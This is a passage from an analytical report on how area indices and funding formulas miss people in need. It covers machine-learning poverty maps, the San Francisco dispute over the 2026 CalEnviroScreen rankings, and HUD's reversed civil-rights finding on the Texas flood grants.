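Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. The first adjusted the average predictions for urban and rural areas to match survey data. This often helped where rural areas were losing out, but it could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States. The second set separate cutoffs for urban and rural areas, which brought their shares of aid close to the right level in all ten countries. Neither method worked well unless officials already knew which areas were urban. Even when urban areas as a whole receive the right share, the aid can still go to the wrong neighbourhoods within them.

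**Urban poverty in Sri Lanka.** In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) combined satellite data with mobile phone records to rank 13,985 small administrative divisions in Sri Lanka. When they selected a quarter of the divisions, their best models identified 83 percent of the poorest quarter, compared with 45 percent when divisions were ranked by how dark they are at night.

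The model's accuracy varied widely by region. When the researchers left out one province at a time and tested the model there, it found 94 percent of the poorest quarter in the wealthy Western Province but only 46 percent in the conflict-affected Northern Province. It also ranked urban divisions less accurately than rural ones. All 1,925 divisions labelled poor in the training data were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

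Those labels come from an index of housing and possessions in the 2012 census. A family can own a phone and a decent house and still struggle to buy food. The asset index missed eight of the 25 larger districts that official estimates ranked poorest by consumption. The 83 percent therefore measures agreement with an imperfect proxy, and the model could be less accurate at finding people with little to spend.

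The inputs also include a map of ethnic groups. Officials may add a race indicator to an index to favour a disadvantaged group, but a learned model uses ethnicity in whatever way best fits its training labels, so it can repeat errors in those labels. Algama and colleagues say that inputs like this map need a clear justification and an audit for discriminatory effects.

**Deciding where to survey.** Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explains 75 percent of the variation in household wealth, about as much as any comparable model. Yet with the poverty line set at 20 on a 100-point wealth index, it predicts that 20 percent of poor neighbourhoods are above the line.

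The researchers therefore gave each prediction a margin of error and classified a neighbourhood only if the whole range fell on one side of the line. This limited mistakes to 5 percent of poor neighbourhoods and 5 percent of better-off ones, but left 31 percent of all neighbourhoods unclassified.

They then simulated aid for the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in 17 countries, using surveys to settle uncertain cases. They varied the share of eligible neighbourhoods that a government would accept leaving out, from none to 30 percent. At every level, their method delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than surveying everywhere or giving to everyone.

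The new method's advantage depends on the budget. Pettersson and colleagues set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a government that surveyed them all would have no money left to distribute. If the budget were ten times as large, a full survey would take a tenth of it, and the new method's advantage would be much smaller.

The limit on exclusion also applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. Suppose 900 eligible neighbourhoods are rural and 100 are urban. If the method leaves out 4 percent of the rural ones and 14 percent of the urban ones, it misses 50 of the 1,000 and still meets a 5 percent limit. Such a gap is plausible because the method tends to give aid directly to poorer rural areas and withhold it from dense city centres. Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating the method separately for each group, which would require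 survey data on every group a government wants to protect.

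## San Francisco's dispute with the 2026 California rankings

California published a draft of CalEnviroScreen (CES) 5.0 five months before the final version, so residents and city officials could check their neighbourhoods' scores before the state used them. Six census tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin, two dense San Francisco neighbourhoods, ranked in the top quarter in the draft but not in the final version. Critics have several explanations for the city's low scores, and the published data support some better than others.

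### From the draft to the final version

OEHHA, the agency that builds the index, released the draft on January 28, 2026, after working with eight community organisations on the changes. According to OEHHA's *Mapping Local Knowledge and Experiences* (2026), all eight wanted the index to cover oil and gas wells. Wells are not widespread enough across California to be a separate indicator, so OEHHA combined them with gas stations, body shops and other small polluters. The draft also added diabetes, and it counted the largest hazardous waste facilities as affecting people up to 4 kilometres away instead of 1. It replaced the 2010 census boundaries with those from 2020, which added more than 1,000 tracts.

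The SF CBO coalition (2026), a group of community-based organisations, wrote that the Tenderloin gained qualifying tracts in the draft rankings, while most of South of Market no longer qualified. At least one tract in Chinatown reached the top quarter. Chinatown is the city's lowest-income neighbourhood and had never been on the state's list, according to Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods*, an investigation first published by the San Francisco Public Press.

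More than 100 Bay Area organisations sent the state three joint letters around the April 1 deadline, Local News Matters reported. OEHHA received more than 100 comments through its website and seven workshops. It rechecked its data, corrected four pollution indicators statewide (diesel particles, hazardous waste, fine particles and cleanup sites) and released the final rankings on July 1. The six tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin had dropped out of the top quarter, CalMatters reported.

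In its responses, OEHHA doesn't attribute this drop to any one correction. One of the Chinatown tracts ranked at the 74.5th percentile, half a point below the cutoff, or roughly 45 places among the 9,030 or so tracts with scores. A correction to other tracts' data could move a tract down that far. For example, the draft had left out some diesel emissions, and restoring them would have raised other tracts above this one.

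The draft did not designate any tracts, so the six tracts did not lose money they already had. But one tract in South of Market that had qualified since 2017 is no longer on the list. CalEPA, which makes the designations, kept its July criteria when it issued the final list in September.

### The Bay Area's small share

The Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC, 2026), the regional planning agency, found that 122 Bay Area tracts qualified in the draft. The region has nearly a fifth of the state's people but had only 5.4 percent of its qualifying tracts. Brightline Defense's *Comment on the California Environmental Protection Agency's Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) gives counts for the final version. The table compares the draft and final counts, with percentages based on the region's 1,764 tracts.

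| Measure | Bay Area tracts | Share of the region's tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter of the draft | 122 | 6.9% |
| Top quarter of the final version | 110 | 6.2% |
| Designated in 2026, including tracts carried over from version 4.0 | 162 | 9.2% |
| Top quarter of the state for housing burden | 249 | 14.1% |
| Disadvantaged on MTC's own map | 441 | 25.0% |

Brightline Defense says that 17 tracts dropped out of the top quarter after the draft. The net loss is 12, so about five others must have risen into it.

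MTC gives two reasons for the low numbers. The first, that the formula weights pollution far more heavily than population characteristics, is wrong, because the two count equally. The second is that many Bay Area tracts are very poor but only moderately polluted. The formula multiplies the two scores, which does limit the overall score of such tracts.

Its other reason is that CES ranks the Bay Area against regions with much worse pollution. CES does this because a statewide ranking is meant to compare regions. MTC's map uses eight demographic measures, including race, age and rent burden, and no pollution data. The gap between 441 tracts and 122 therefore comes largely from the two maps defining disadvantage differently, and it can't show that CES does a bad job of measuring disadvantage as CES defines it.

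**Comparing versions 4.0 and 5.0.** MTC says that several Bay Area communities lost their status between the two versions because the method changed, while conditions stayed the same. Tract boundaries also changed, and MTC/ABAG's *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis* describes how staff used population counts to transfer each tract's old status to the new map. For example, when an old tract was split, a new tract inherited its status if at least half of the new tract's people came from the old one. The results therefore mix changes in scores with changes in boundaries. MTC has published the method, but it keeps the result tables, including the region's count under version 4.0, in an internal folder.

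Other published counts give a rough estimate of the Bay Area's losses. Of its 162 designated tracts, 110 qualify on their new score. Most or all of the other 52 were designated only because they overlap with tracts designated under version 4.0, although up to nine could qualify for extreme pollution alone. At least 43 tracts therefore no longer qualify on their score, which is at least 28 percent of those that had qualified (43 ÷ 153). The same calculation for the whole state gives about 16 percent (436 ÷ 2,695). The Bay Area seems to have lost a larger share than the rest of California, but at least 384 of the 436 tracts that CalEPA carried over are outside the region.

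MTC also attributes many falls of 20 percentile points or more to "statewide re-ranking", but this is unlikely to be the main cause. For a tract to drop 20 points that way, about 1,800 others would have to overtake it, yet roughly 80 percent of tracts in the top quarter stayed there between versions. Falls that large probably come mostly from the tract's own figures, because its boundaries or residents changed, its data contained errors, or it scored low on a new indicator.

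The Bay Area as a whole has received substantial state climate funding. MTC counts $3.15 billion by November 2024, about a quarter of the roughly $12.6 billion statewide total implied by a state report that the City and County of San Francisco (2026) cites. Brightline Defense replies that large transit projects inflate regional totals without doing much for the poorest neighbourhoods nearby. Both points can be right, but Brightline's is more relevant to tenants in Chinatown.

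### Rich newcomers and poor tenants

Critics also say tract averages hide poor people who live beside rich ones. In San Francisco, luxury towers stand next to single-room occupancy hotels (SROs), where tenants rent one small room and often share a kitchen and bathroom.

Suppose a tract has 2,000 residents and half of them are poor. A developer builds apartments for 2,000 more people, of whom 5 percent are poor. The poverty rate falls from 50 to 27.5 percent, even though the number of poor residents rises from 1,000 to 1,100.

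This explanation fits South of Market well. Median household income roughly doubled in the tract that had qualified since 2017, according to Inside Climate News. Brightline Defense compared an old tract there with its closest match in version 5.0. The new tract does not qualify, but it still ranks above the 75th percentile for diesel, traffic, cleanup sites, hazardous waste and overall pollution burden, so its population score must be the reason. OEHHA accepts that population scores have fallen across the Bay Area and that wealthier people moving in may be the cause.

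Averaging across mixed incomes may have left the six tracts that dropped out after the draft close to the cutoff, but something else pushed them below it. Their residents hardly changed in five months, and the corrections OEHHA listed were all to pollution data.

The evidence on housing costs is weaker than Brightline Defense suggests. The group points out that 249 Bay Area tracts are in the state's top quarter for housing burden and that only 55 of them qualify overall. But those 249 are 14 percent of the region's tracts, compared with 25 percent statewide, so the Bay Area is underrepresented even on the indicator that critics say best shows its hardship. These tracts are also more likely to qualify than others in the region, since 22 percent of them do, compared with 6 percent of all Bay Area tracts. The mismatch between housing burden and overall score matters more for housing grants,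 where a project's chances can depend on a score based mostly on other indicators.

The city's utility found that 10 of San Francisco's 234 tracts accounted for almost 20 percent of overdue electricity accounts over two years, and that many of the 10 were not designated. Overdue accounts, which are not part of the index, are a direct sign of people struggling to pay, though the utility did not adjust for how many customers each tract has.

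City officials also argue that CES undercounts people in crowded areas. Cyndy Comerford of the city's environment department contrasted rural tracts of 1,000 people with San Francisco tracts of 11,000. If the ranking favoured thinly populated tracts, the top quarter would hold a smaller share of California's people than of its tracts. But by CalEPA's figures it holds 24.8 percent of both. Some crowded tracts may still be disadvantaged, but the ranking has no general bias towards thinly populated ones.

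### Missing data on air indoors and out

CES has no indicator for indoor air because statewide data are lacking. In a 2021 Brightline Defense survey of single-room occupancy (SRO) residents, 57 percent had chronic conditions worsened by bad air from events such as wildfires, and only 18 percent could afford an air filter. Benjamin Huynh, who led the audit of CES 4.0, told CalMatters that indoor air data exist for San Francisco but not for the whole state.

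Nobody can fully test this complaint against the index because the data it concerns are missing, but the formula shows roughly how much an indoor air indicator could matter. Suppose a tract averages 50 on both pollution components and ranks at the 99th percentile for indoor air. Adding indoor air as a ninth exposure indicator would raise the tract's exposure average to 55.4 and its pollution burden from 50 to 53.6, increasing its overall score by about 7 percent. That might be enough for the Chinatown tract at 74.5, but only if other tracts did not rise too, and old, crowded housing in Los Angeles or the Central Valley could also have bad indoor air. In South of Market, measured pollution is already high, so the shortfall is in the other half of the score, which a new pollution indicator would not change.

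San Francisco also found gaps in the outdoor data. The pesticide indicator covers only farm use, which puts cities at a disadvantage. The city says at least half of California's pesticide use is urban. OEHHA agrees that adding other pesticides could improve the indicator but has no suitable tract-level data.

The city also objects that the fine-particle figures for San Francisco come mainly from one monitoring station and don't rise near freeways. CES puts the city's average at about 8.1 micrograms per cubic metre, while a 2025 study that the city cites found 11.6. That study was about wildfire smoke and asthma, so it may have covered different years or used different methods.

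Local measurements would be more accurate, but using them would create another bias. Álvaro Alvarado, who oversees CES at OEHHA, told reporters that "the more affluent communities are going to have the most data". If more monitoring tends to reveal more pollution, accepting local data would favour the cities that could afford to collect it.

### The check on Hunters Point

Residents of Bayview-Hunters Point, in the city's south-east, had the most specific complaint. The area includes a former naval shipyard that is now a federal Superfund site, one of the country's most contaminated places. In its *Public Comment on Draft CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, the Bayview Hunters Point/Southeast San Francisco AB 617 Community Steering Committee described more than a century of disinvestment and toxic contamination. Yet the shipyard's tract had fallen from the 83rd percentile in version 4.0 to the 43rd in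 the draft.

The City and County of San Francisco reviewed the indicators. The tract still ranked at the 98th percentile for cleanup sites and solid waste, the 99th for groundwater threats and the 92nd for asthma, but its diesel rank had dropped from the 99th percentile to the 11th. In another Bayview tract, the diesel rank had dropped from the 98th percentile to the 26th.

OEHHA examined the shipyard tract separately and found and corrected two mistakes in the draft. The draft had left out part of the diesel emissions from smaller, scattered sources. In version 4.0, construction and mining equipment had been the tract's main source of diesel pollution. The draft had also omitted a large producer of hazardous waste because the producer's address was wrong.

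The 88-point drop in diesel, one of eight exposure indicators, would alone have taken about 7 points off the tract's pollution burden. But the corrections did not undo the fall. OEHHA says that the tract's population had doubled since version 4.0 with no change in its boundaries, and that wealthier people moving into new homes had probably lowered its population score. OEHHA inferred this from the population growth and did not follow individual households. It accepts that newcomers do not improve the environment for existing residents.

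The tract's high rankings for cleanup sites, groundwater threats and solid waste also count for less, because they fall under environmental effects, a component that CES gives half weight. CES has no indicator for radioactive contamination, one of the shipyard's main hazards. A tract that contains a Superfund site can therefore get a middling score.

Drops this steep are rare. OEHHA found that 183 tracts, about 2 percent of the total, moved more than 30 percentile points between versions, and only 38 of those had been above the 75th percentile. It attributes most of the 38 drops to new boundaries, but those can't explain this drop. The state now flags tracts with sharp changes on its map and advises users to look at local evidence. Bayview-Hunters Point keeps its designation for now because it carries over from version 4.0.

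### The state's reply

OEHHA's main answer is that scores are relative. A neighbourhood can have serious problems and still rank low because other places are worse off, and its score can fall even if its air hasn't improved. This is a good answer to the complaint that conditions haven't changed, but it doesn't justify rankings based on wrong inputs, as happened in Hunters Point.

OEHHA spokesperson Amy Gilson told CalMatters that the corrections made "very minor changes to the indicator scores" of some Bay Area tracts and only slightly affected the region's share of the top quarter. That share did fall only slightly, from 6.9 to 6.2 percent. But a minor change in score can still make a tract near the cutoff ineligible, and the earlier audit estimated that designation roughly doubles a tract's funding.

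Gilson also noted that places outside the top quarter can still get climate money, because state law reserves some for low-income communities, but this may not be enough. Comerford said San Francisco's environment department had just lost an urban greening grant, largely because many of the tracts it would have served were not designated.

Finally, OEHHA says that CES is a statewide screening tool and was never meant to capture conditions within a neighbourhood. It advises officials to use local data and residents' knowledge alongside the scores. This is sensible advice, but OEHHA's parent agency, CalEPA, doesn't follow it in its designation. CalEPA uses the score to decide eligibility for most tracts, and none of its four criteria lets a neighbourhood qualify on local evidence.

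San Francisco wants the state to take into account a local map, which combines CES data with the city's own and identifies 13 environmental justice communities. Only four of them count as disadvantaged under the state's rules, according to San Francisco departments (2026). But the city's map is also relative. It selects the most burdened third of San Francisco, so some communities would qualify even if the whole city were better off than the rest of California.

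### Who gained elsewhere

About 80 percent of the top quarter is unchanged since version 4.0, so roughly 450 of its 2,259 tracts are new, replacing those that dropped out. Some of the new tracts may be pieces of older tracts with new boundaries.

CalEPA reports that 9.7 million people live in the top quarter of tracts but doesn't say who lives in the tracts that gained. The new indicators are only a rough guide to who they are. Counting oil and gas wells should help places near oil fields, and counting diabetes should help places where the disease is common. Diabetes has over twice the weight of small air toxic sites.

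This gap makes it impossible to say whether the update harmed marginalised people overall. The new tracts could contain more or fewer poor people of colour than the ones that dropped out. If they contain more, the update would have reached greater need even though San Francisco lost out. The scores are public, so an auditor could compare each group's undercoverage under the two versions. This would be especially useful for Chinatown, because Brightline Defense and MTC gave figures for tracts rather than for people in need.

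OEHHA's summary of the comments also mentions concerns that the composite score fails to reflect large rural tracts. Alvarado said his team had considered adjusting for population but decided against it because doing so would favour dense areas over rural ones, even where the rural areas were more polluted.

### Residents' testimony as evidence

Shirley Jackson, who is 73, has lived in an SRO in South of Market for 15 years. She has asthma and has survived two cancers. She told reporters for the investigation republished by Inside Climate News that her doctor suggested keeping her window shut. But her building has no ventilation system, so she gets no fresh air with the window closed, and smoke and soot come in when she opens it. An outdoor pollution reading for her tract would not capture her exposure, which depends on the building.

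A Chinatown tenant whom the reporters call Ming shares an 80-square-foot room with her family, including a seven-year-old son with asthma. A doctor gave her a letter telling the landlord to improve the room, but she never delivered it because she was afraid of losing a home that costs $200 a month. Even a new dataset might miss cases like hers. If the state measured bad housing by tenants' complaints, it would leave out people too frightened to complain, much as emergency records leave out people who avoid hospitals.

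Testimony can also expose mistakes. People in Bayview-Hunters Point said that the draft's diesel and hazardous waste figures could not be right. OEHHA could check this against its records, and it found errors in both figures. Jackson's and Ming's accounts are harder to verify. Their doctors may well be right that the buildings harm their health, but two cases can't show how many SRO tenants are ill because of their housing.

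Testimony also can't settle which parts of California should come first. Jackson can describe her room, but she can't say whether it is worse than a farmworker's trailer near Fresno, and a reserved fund forces the state to make that comparison. Commenters are also not a representative sample. According to Brightline Defense, more than 30 of the 58 written submissions on the draft raised the Bay Area's representation, although the region has under a fifth of the state's tracts. Brightline Defense presents this as a measure of how badly the index fails there. It may equally reflect how many well-organised groups the Bay Area has, and community groups had made similar arguments about the draft of version 4.0 in 2021. A poor town without such groups could have equally bad data that nobody reports.

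## The civil-rights finding against Texas flood grants

Two Texas community groups filed a civil-rights complaint about a funding formula with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In its *Letter Finding Noncompliance with Title VI and Section 109* (2022), HUD found that the Texas General Land Office, which distributes the state's disaster grants, had discriminated against Black and Hispanic residents. HUD withdrew that finding under a new administration in its *Letter of Determination and Finding of Compliance* (January 2026). Both decisions concern the same formula and mostly the same figures.

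### How the competition scored projects

Hurricane Harvey flooded the Texas coast in August 2017. Two years later, HUD gave Texas about $4.3 billion to reduce damage from future disasters. At least half had to benefit people with low or moderate incomes, and at least half had to go to the areas HUD had designated as worst hit, which included Houston and the surrounding Harris County. The land office planned to award about $2.1 billion through a competition in two rounds. In the first, worth about $1 billion, cities, counties and other public bodies applied to fund projects such as drainage or buying out flood-prone homes.

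Reviewers scored each project with a published points formula rather than a model learned from data. A project could earn up to 105 points and needed at least 65. Two area indices were worth up to 10 points each, one for county disaster risk and one for social vulnerability. The social vulnerability index has 29 variables, including the Black and Hispanic shares of the population, so it isn't the CDC index that health officials used for vaccines.

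HUD objected to two rules. The first split the money into two competitions of about $500 million each, one for the areas HUD had designated, with 8.1 million people, and one for 29 counties the state had added, with 1.1 million. That made $62 available per resident in the first group and $458 in the second. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the added counties, so on average more money was available per White resident than per Black resident.

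| Group | Share living in the added counties | Average available per person |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 16% | $125 |
| Hispanic | 11% | $105 |
| Black | 7% | $90 |

The figure for Black residents, for example, is 0.93 × $62 + 0.07 × $458. The figures are amounts that a group's areas could compete for, not money that anyone received.

The division also meant the two groups of applicants faced different standards. The lowest winning score was 65.27 in the added counties and 78 in the areas HUD had designated. Of the applications that scored between those two figures, 33 from the added counties won and 64 from the designated areas lost.

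The second rule gave up to 10 points for the share of the applicant's population that a project would serve:

Points = 10 × people who benefit ÷ population of the applying jurisdiction

HUD gives the example of a town of 50,000 and a city of a million that each propose a $100 million project to protect 50,000 people. The town gets 10 points and the city gets 0.5. Because the land office capped each project at $100 million, the city could match the town's score only by protecting all of its million residents for the same money. Winning projects cost about $1,600 per person on average, so $100 million would protect about 62,500 people. In Houston, which has 2.3 million residents, that would earn 0.27 points.

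One project in Houston's applications would have protected 8,845 people in Kashmere Gardens, a majority-Black neighbourhood. HUD gives its score on this rule as 0.37, but the formula produces 0.04. HUD probably mistook the percentage of residents served for the score. Either way, the project earned almost no points, though it would have earned all 10 if those 8,845 people had formed a separate town. The score depended on municipal boundaries, much as a poverty rate depends on tract boundaries.

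Jurisdictions with more than 100,000 people submitted 67 applications, and one won. Houston and Harris County received nothing for their own projects. Four smaller places within the county won a total of $90 million, or 9 percent of the money, although the county had 51 percent of the eligible population.

### Who would have benefited under other rules

HUD estimated that without the two rules, more than $300 million would have gone to different projects. Nearly a million more people would have benefited, about 600,000 of them minority residents (HUD's term for everyone except non-Hispanic white people). Nearly four times as many Black people and more than twice as many Hispanic people would have benefited.

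The difference in money is much smaller. HUD put it at $40 million to $80 million more for minority residents, or 4 to 8 percent of the round. One project proposed by the Harris County Flood Control District would have protected nearly 800,000 people. If this was the district project that HUD calculated would have won in a combined contest, it accounts for most of the extra million people.

About 60 percent of the extra beneficiaries would have been minority residents, the same as their share of the eligible population. Much of the effect on minority residents as a whole therefore came from funding projects that served fewer people. The larger relative gain for Black residents suggests that the two rules were also less favourable to them than to Hispanic residents.

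HUD's estimate is based on the assumption that applicants would have proposed the same projects under different rules. HUD acknowledged that published criteria influence what cities apply for, and thought this made its estimate too low. Huynh and colleagues did not face this problem, because CalEnviroScreen scores census tracts without taking applications.

### The state's defence

The land office's main answer was that most beneficiaries were minority residents. According to HUD's summary of the appeal, the state counted 1.5 million beneficiaries across the Harvey competition and two similar ones for floods in 2015 and 2016, of whom about 1.2 million were Hispanic, Black, Asian or from other minority groups. This is a strong reply to the claim that minority residents in general lost out.

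This reply is weaker for Black residents. About a million of those beneficiaries were Hispanic, and all other minority groups together totalled about 216,000, or 14 percent of all beneficiaries. Black people alone made up 13.5 percent of residents in the eligible counties. On these rounded figures, Black residents were underrepresented unless they made up more than nine in ten of the 216,000.

The complainants' own analysis of the Harvey round also found that Black people were underrepresented in winning projects and white people overrepresented, but it did not find that Hispanic people were underrepresented. However, it averaged across projects, so a project serving a few hundred people counted as much as one serving nearly 50,000.

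The state also pointed to its actions after the first round, when, following an outcry in Houston, Land Commissioner George P. Bush cancelled the second round and proposed giving $750 million directly to Harris County. In a letter to the Justice Department, the Texas General Land Office (2025) complained that HUD had dismissed this money as "marginal" and described the competition as race-neutral and based on merit.

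With the $750 million added to its $90 million from the first round, Harris County gets 48 percent of the combined $1.75 billion, close to its 51 percent share of the eligible population. But this calculation leaves out other spending, including a second round of $1.2 billion. According to The Texas Tribune, the land office's revised plan for that round also sent a disproportionate amount to whiter inland counties at less risk of disaster. The money for Harris County also did not help Beaumont and Port Arthur, two other cities with large Black populations.

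### The disparate-impact test

Disparate impact is a legal claim that a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it to. The complainant must first identify the rule and show that it causes a substantial difference in how groups are affected. The organisation that made the rule must then prove that it needs the rule to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory aim. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory rule would serve the same aim.

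HUD applied these steps to the Texas competition twice and reached opposite conclusions.

| Step | HUD in 2022 | HUD in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | Division of the money; points for share of population served | The same two rules |
| Substantial difference caused by the rule | Less money available per person, higher winning scores and fewer beneficiaries | No sound baseline; costly proposals helped explain Houston's losses |
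| Justification | Neither rule was necessary | Following HUD's guidelines and investing in rural areas were legitimate aims |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Part of the state's burden to justify its rules | The state adopted one by funding Harris County directly |

On causation, HUD makes a good case in its 2026 letter that Houston's proposals were expensive. The Kashmere Gardens project would have cost $94 million, or more than $10,000 per person. Even with all 10 points for the share of population served, it would have scored barely above 65 and still lost. Pasadena, a city of about 154,000 in Harris County, received only about 3.2 of those 10 points but won with a project that cost $959 per person and served an area that was 84 percent Hispanic.

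But Houston's costs don't explain the other losses. In 2022 HUD calculated that about eight more projects from its designated areas, including one in Beaumont, would have won in a single contest. HUD later objected to that calculation because the first letter did not disclose the racial make-up of the areas those projects would have served or explain how HUD arrived at $40 million to $80 million. That criticism is fair, since nobody could reproduce the estimate from the letter alone.

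The dispute over a baseline is harder to settle. HUD argued in 2026 that investigators should have considered all of the state's spending from the grant, not one round of one programme. It cited a 2011 appeals court ruling that judging a formula by a single element, or by selected places, would "expose almost any grant formula to litigation". The court's concern was reasonable, because most formulas contain some element that disadvantages each group. But the objection is weaker against a comparison of the whole round with and without the disputed rules. Combining all the programmes can also hide harm done by one of them.

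HUD's notice partly supports both sides on whether the equal split was justified. It required at least half of the money to go to the designated areas and let the state decide where to use the rest, so the state could split the money equally but did not have to. The state's risk index gave little support for an equal split. No applicant from the added counties scored the full 10 points for disaster risk, while 99 of the 128 losing applicants from the designated areas scored 9 or 10.

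Helping small towns is a legitimate aim, but the state had other ways to pursue it. The land office drafted and rejected a formula that would have reserved 20 percent of the money for the added counties, still well above their 12 percent share of the population. HUD's claim that the state later found an alternative is a weak defence of the first round, because the direct grant to Harris County did not change that round's awards.

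### How legal proof differs from an audit

A statistical audit only needs to measure a difference between groups and estimate the uncertainty. A legal finding also requires identifying a rule that caused the difference and judging whether the reasons for the rule were good enough. A formula can therefore be lawful even if it has a large, well-measured effect on one group.

The standard of proof is usually lower in civil cases than in research. A claimant has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while researchers often look for a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero. HUD's 2022 letter contains no confidence intervals, but they would have added little, because HUD had data on every application and the main uncertainty was what cities would have proposed under other rules.

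HUD's *Supplemental Letter of Findings of Noncompliance* (2025) draws on internal documents and two days of sworn testimony, evidence that outside auditors rarely see. Some of the land office's draft formulas gave disaster risk and social vulnerability up to 30 percent of the weight each, but each ended up with less than 10 percent of the points. Outside experts had warned that the disaster-risk index did not assess coastal flooding. The state had told HUD that using the vulnerability index showed it had considered the needs of racial and ethnic groups, but it later testified that it had no data showing that the index's scores matched where minority residents lived.

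### From the finding to its withdrawal

HUD upheld its finding on appeal in May 2022, and Texas refused to negotiate a settlement. In April 2023, HUD referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to act and returned it two days later for further investigation.

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, HUD went further and accused the land office of intentional discrimination. Its staff had testified that they designed the population-share rule to help rural applicants compete with Houston and Harris County. They also said they knew coastal areas faced greater risk and had more minority residents, but that before choosing projects they had not analysed how the competition would affect racial groups.

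HUD referred the case to the Justice Department again, then withdrew the referral a month later under the Trump administration. In January 2026 it closed the investigation, saying that 80,000 pages of state records contained no direct evidence of a racial motive. It added that the land office had exempted Houston and Harris County from its usual scoring of management capacity because including that measure would have lowered their scores.

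The testimony is good evidence that Texas meant to favour rural applicants and could have foreseen the effect on Black residents, but much weaker evidence that it favoured those applicants because of race. Texas Housers (2026), one of the two groups that complained, rejected the reversal and said it would keep pursuing the case. No court has ruled on whether the competition was discriminatory, though the groups can still sue.

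### Federal rule changes in 2025 and 2026

HUD's first finding relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Federal agencies' regulations had extended the ban to unintentional discrimination. In 2001 the Supreme Court treated Title VI itself as covering only intentional discrimination and ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulations on unintentional discrimination. This left the agencies to enforce those regulations.

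In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. The Department of Justice rescinded its Title VI disparate-impact provisions that December, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports a similar final rule from the federal health department, which funds state health programmes. HUD has proposed removing the clause on which it based its 2022 finding.

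Housing law is different because a disparate-impact claim does not depend on an agency's regulation. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains, though it set safeguards against abusive ones. In January 2026 HUD proposed removing its housing regulations on disparate impact and leaving the standard to the courts. The act may be little help to people who lose out under an area index, because climate grants and vaccine doses rarely involve housing. In its 2026 letter, HUD questioned whether the act covered even the Texas flood grants.

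Under these changes, an audit that finds a formula has cost a group money can still be used as evidence of intent to discriminate, but agencies that have dropped their disparate-impact rules will no longer treat that effect alone as a violation. State enforcement may continue. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections.

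## Evidence on ways to reduce the harm

Developers can correct a plain mistake in an index, such as the missing standardisation in the Area Deprivation Index. The remedy is less clear when several formulas are defensible and each leaves out different people. A government can then make more areas eligible, soften the cutoff, assess smaller areas or individual households, or let people challenge results. Each of these options reduces one targeting error but can increase another. Most of the evidence is about who would qualify for money, not who would receive it.

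### Qualifying under any of several models

Huynh and colleagues propose designating a tract if any one of several models selects it. California had already partly done this in 2022, when CalEPA honoured designations from version 3.0 of CalEnviroScreen as well as version 4.0. This added 307 tracts to the 1,984 with top-quarter scores on the newer version. Huynh and colleagues estimate that the change reduced the index's sensitivity by 40.7 percent, and that adding their own alternative formula as a third model would bring the reduction to 71.0 percent.

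They also report that an additional model would increase the number of tracts by only 10 percent while cutting sensitivity by 51.1 percent. They don't state the starting point, but the arithmetic fits the step from two models to three. Two models leave 59.3 percent of the original sensitivity and three leave 29.0 percent:

(59.3 − 29.0) ÷ 59.3 = 51.1%

The 10 percent is therefore probably an increase on the 2,291 tracts that qualify under two versions.

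| Models accepted | Tracts | Sensitivity left |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 | 1,984 | 100% |
| Versions 3.0 and 4.0 | 2,291 | 59.3% |
| Both versions and the alternative formula | About 2,520 | 29.0% |

On this reading, the full 71.0 percent reduction requires about 27 percent more tracts than version 4.0 alone, not 10 percent. The third model is also no more efficient than the second, since both add seven or eight tracts for each percentage point of the original sensitivity they remove.

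Part of the reduction follows from how the auditors measured sensitivity, because the third model is one of the seven alternatives they used. Once the state accepts that model's tracts, they can no longer count as uncertain. An untried formula could still change the status of other tracts. A state could eliminate sensitivity altogether by designating every tract, but designation would then be worthless.

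If a state designates every tract that any of its models selects, a group's undercoverage can't be higher than under the best single model for that group. Tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation if cancer and kidney disease were added to the index. If the state accepted tracts selected by either version, those tracts would stay and others would join them. Leakage may rise, because some of the extra tracts will have fewer people in need. The approach also does nothing for people whom every model misses, such as tenants with bad indoor air.

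### California's 2026 designation

CalEPA kept this approach in its final designation of September 2026. Besides the 2,259 top-scoring tracts, OEHHA lists 436 carried over from version 4.0, 9 highly polluted tracts without an overall score, and tribal land.

Each of the three additions fills a gap left by the score. CalEPA says that 73 tracts have no overall score because their population data are missing or unreliable, and the nine are the most polluted of these. A tract on the new boundaries carries over if it overlaps by at least 25 percent with one designated in 2022. Any threshold from 15 to 50 percent would have changed the count by only two tracts.

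Carrying tracts over protects them for only one more round. Tracts that kept their status in 2022 only because of version 3.0 have now lost it, unless their new score qualifies them. Brightline Defense (2026) counts 25 such tracts in the Bay Area, including one in Richmond with a heavily contaminated industrial site. The group argues that losing status partway through a long cleanup could cut off funding for the work.

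An older version also uses older data, which the auditors' third model does not. Carry-over protects tracts that lost their place because the method changed, but it also protects tracts where conditions have improved.

### The cost of a longer list

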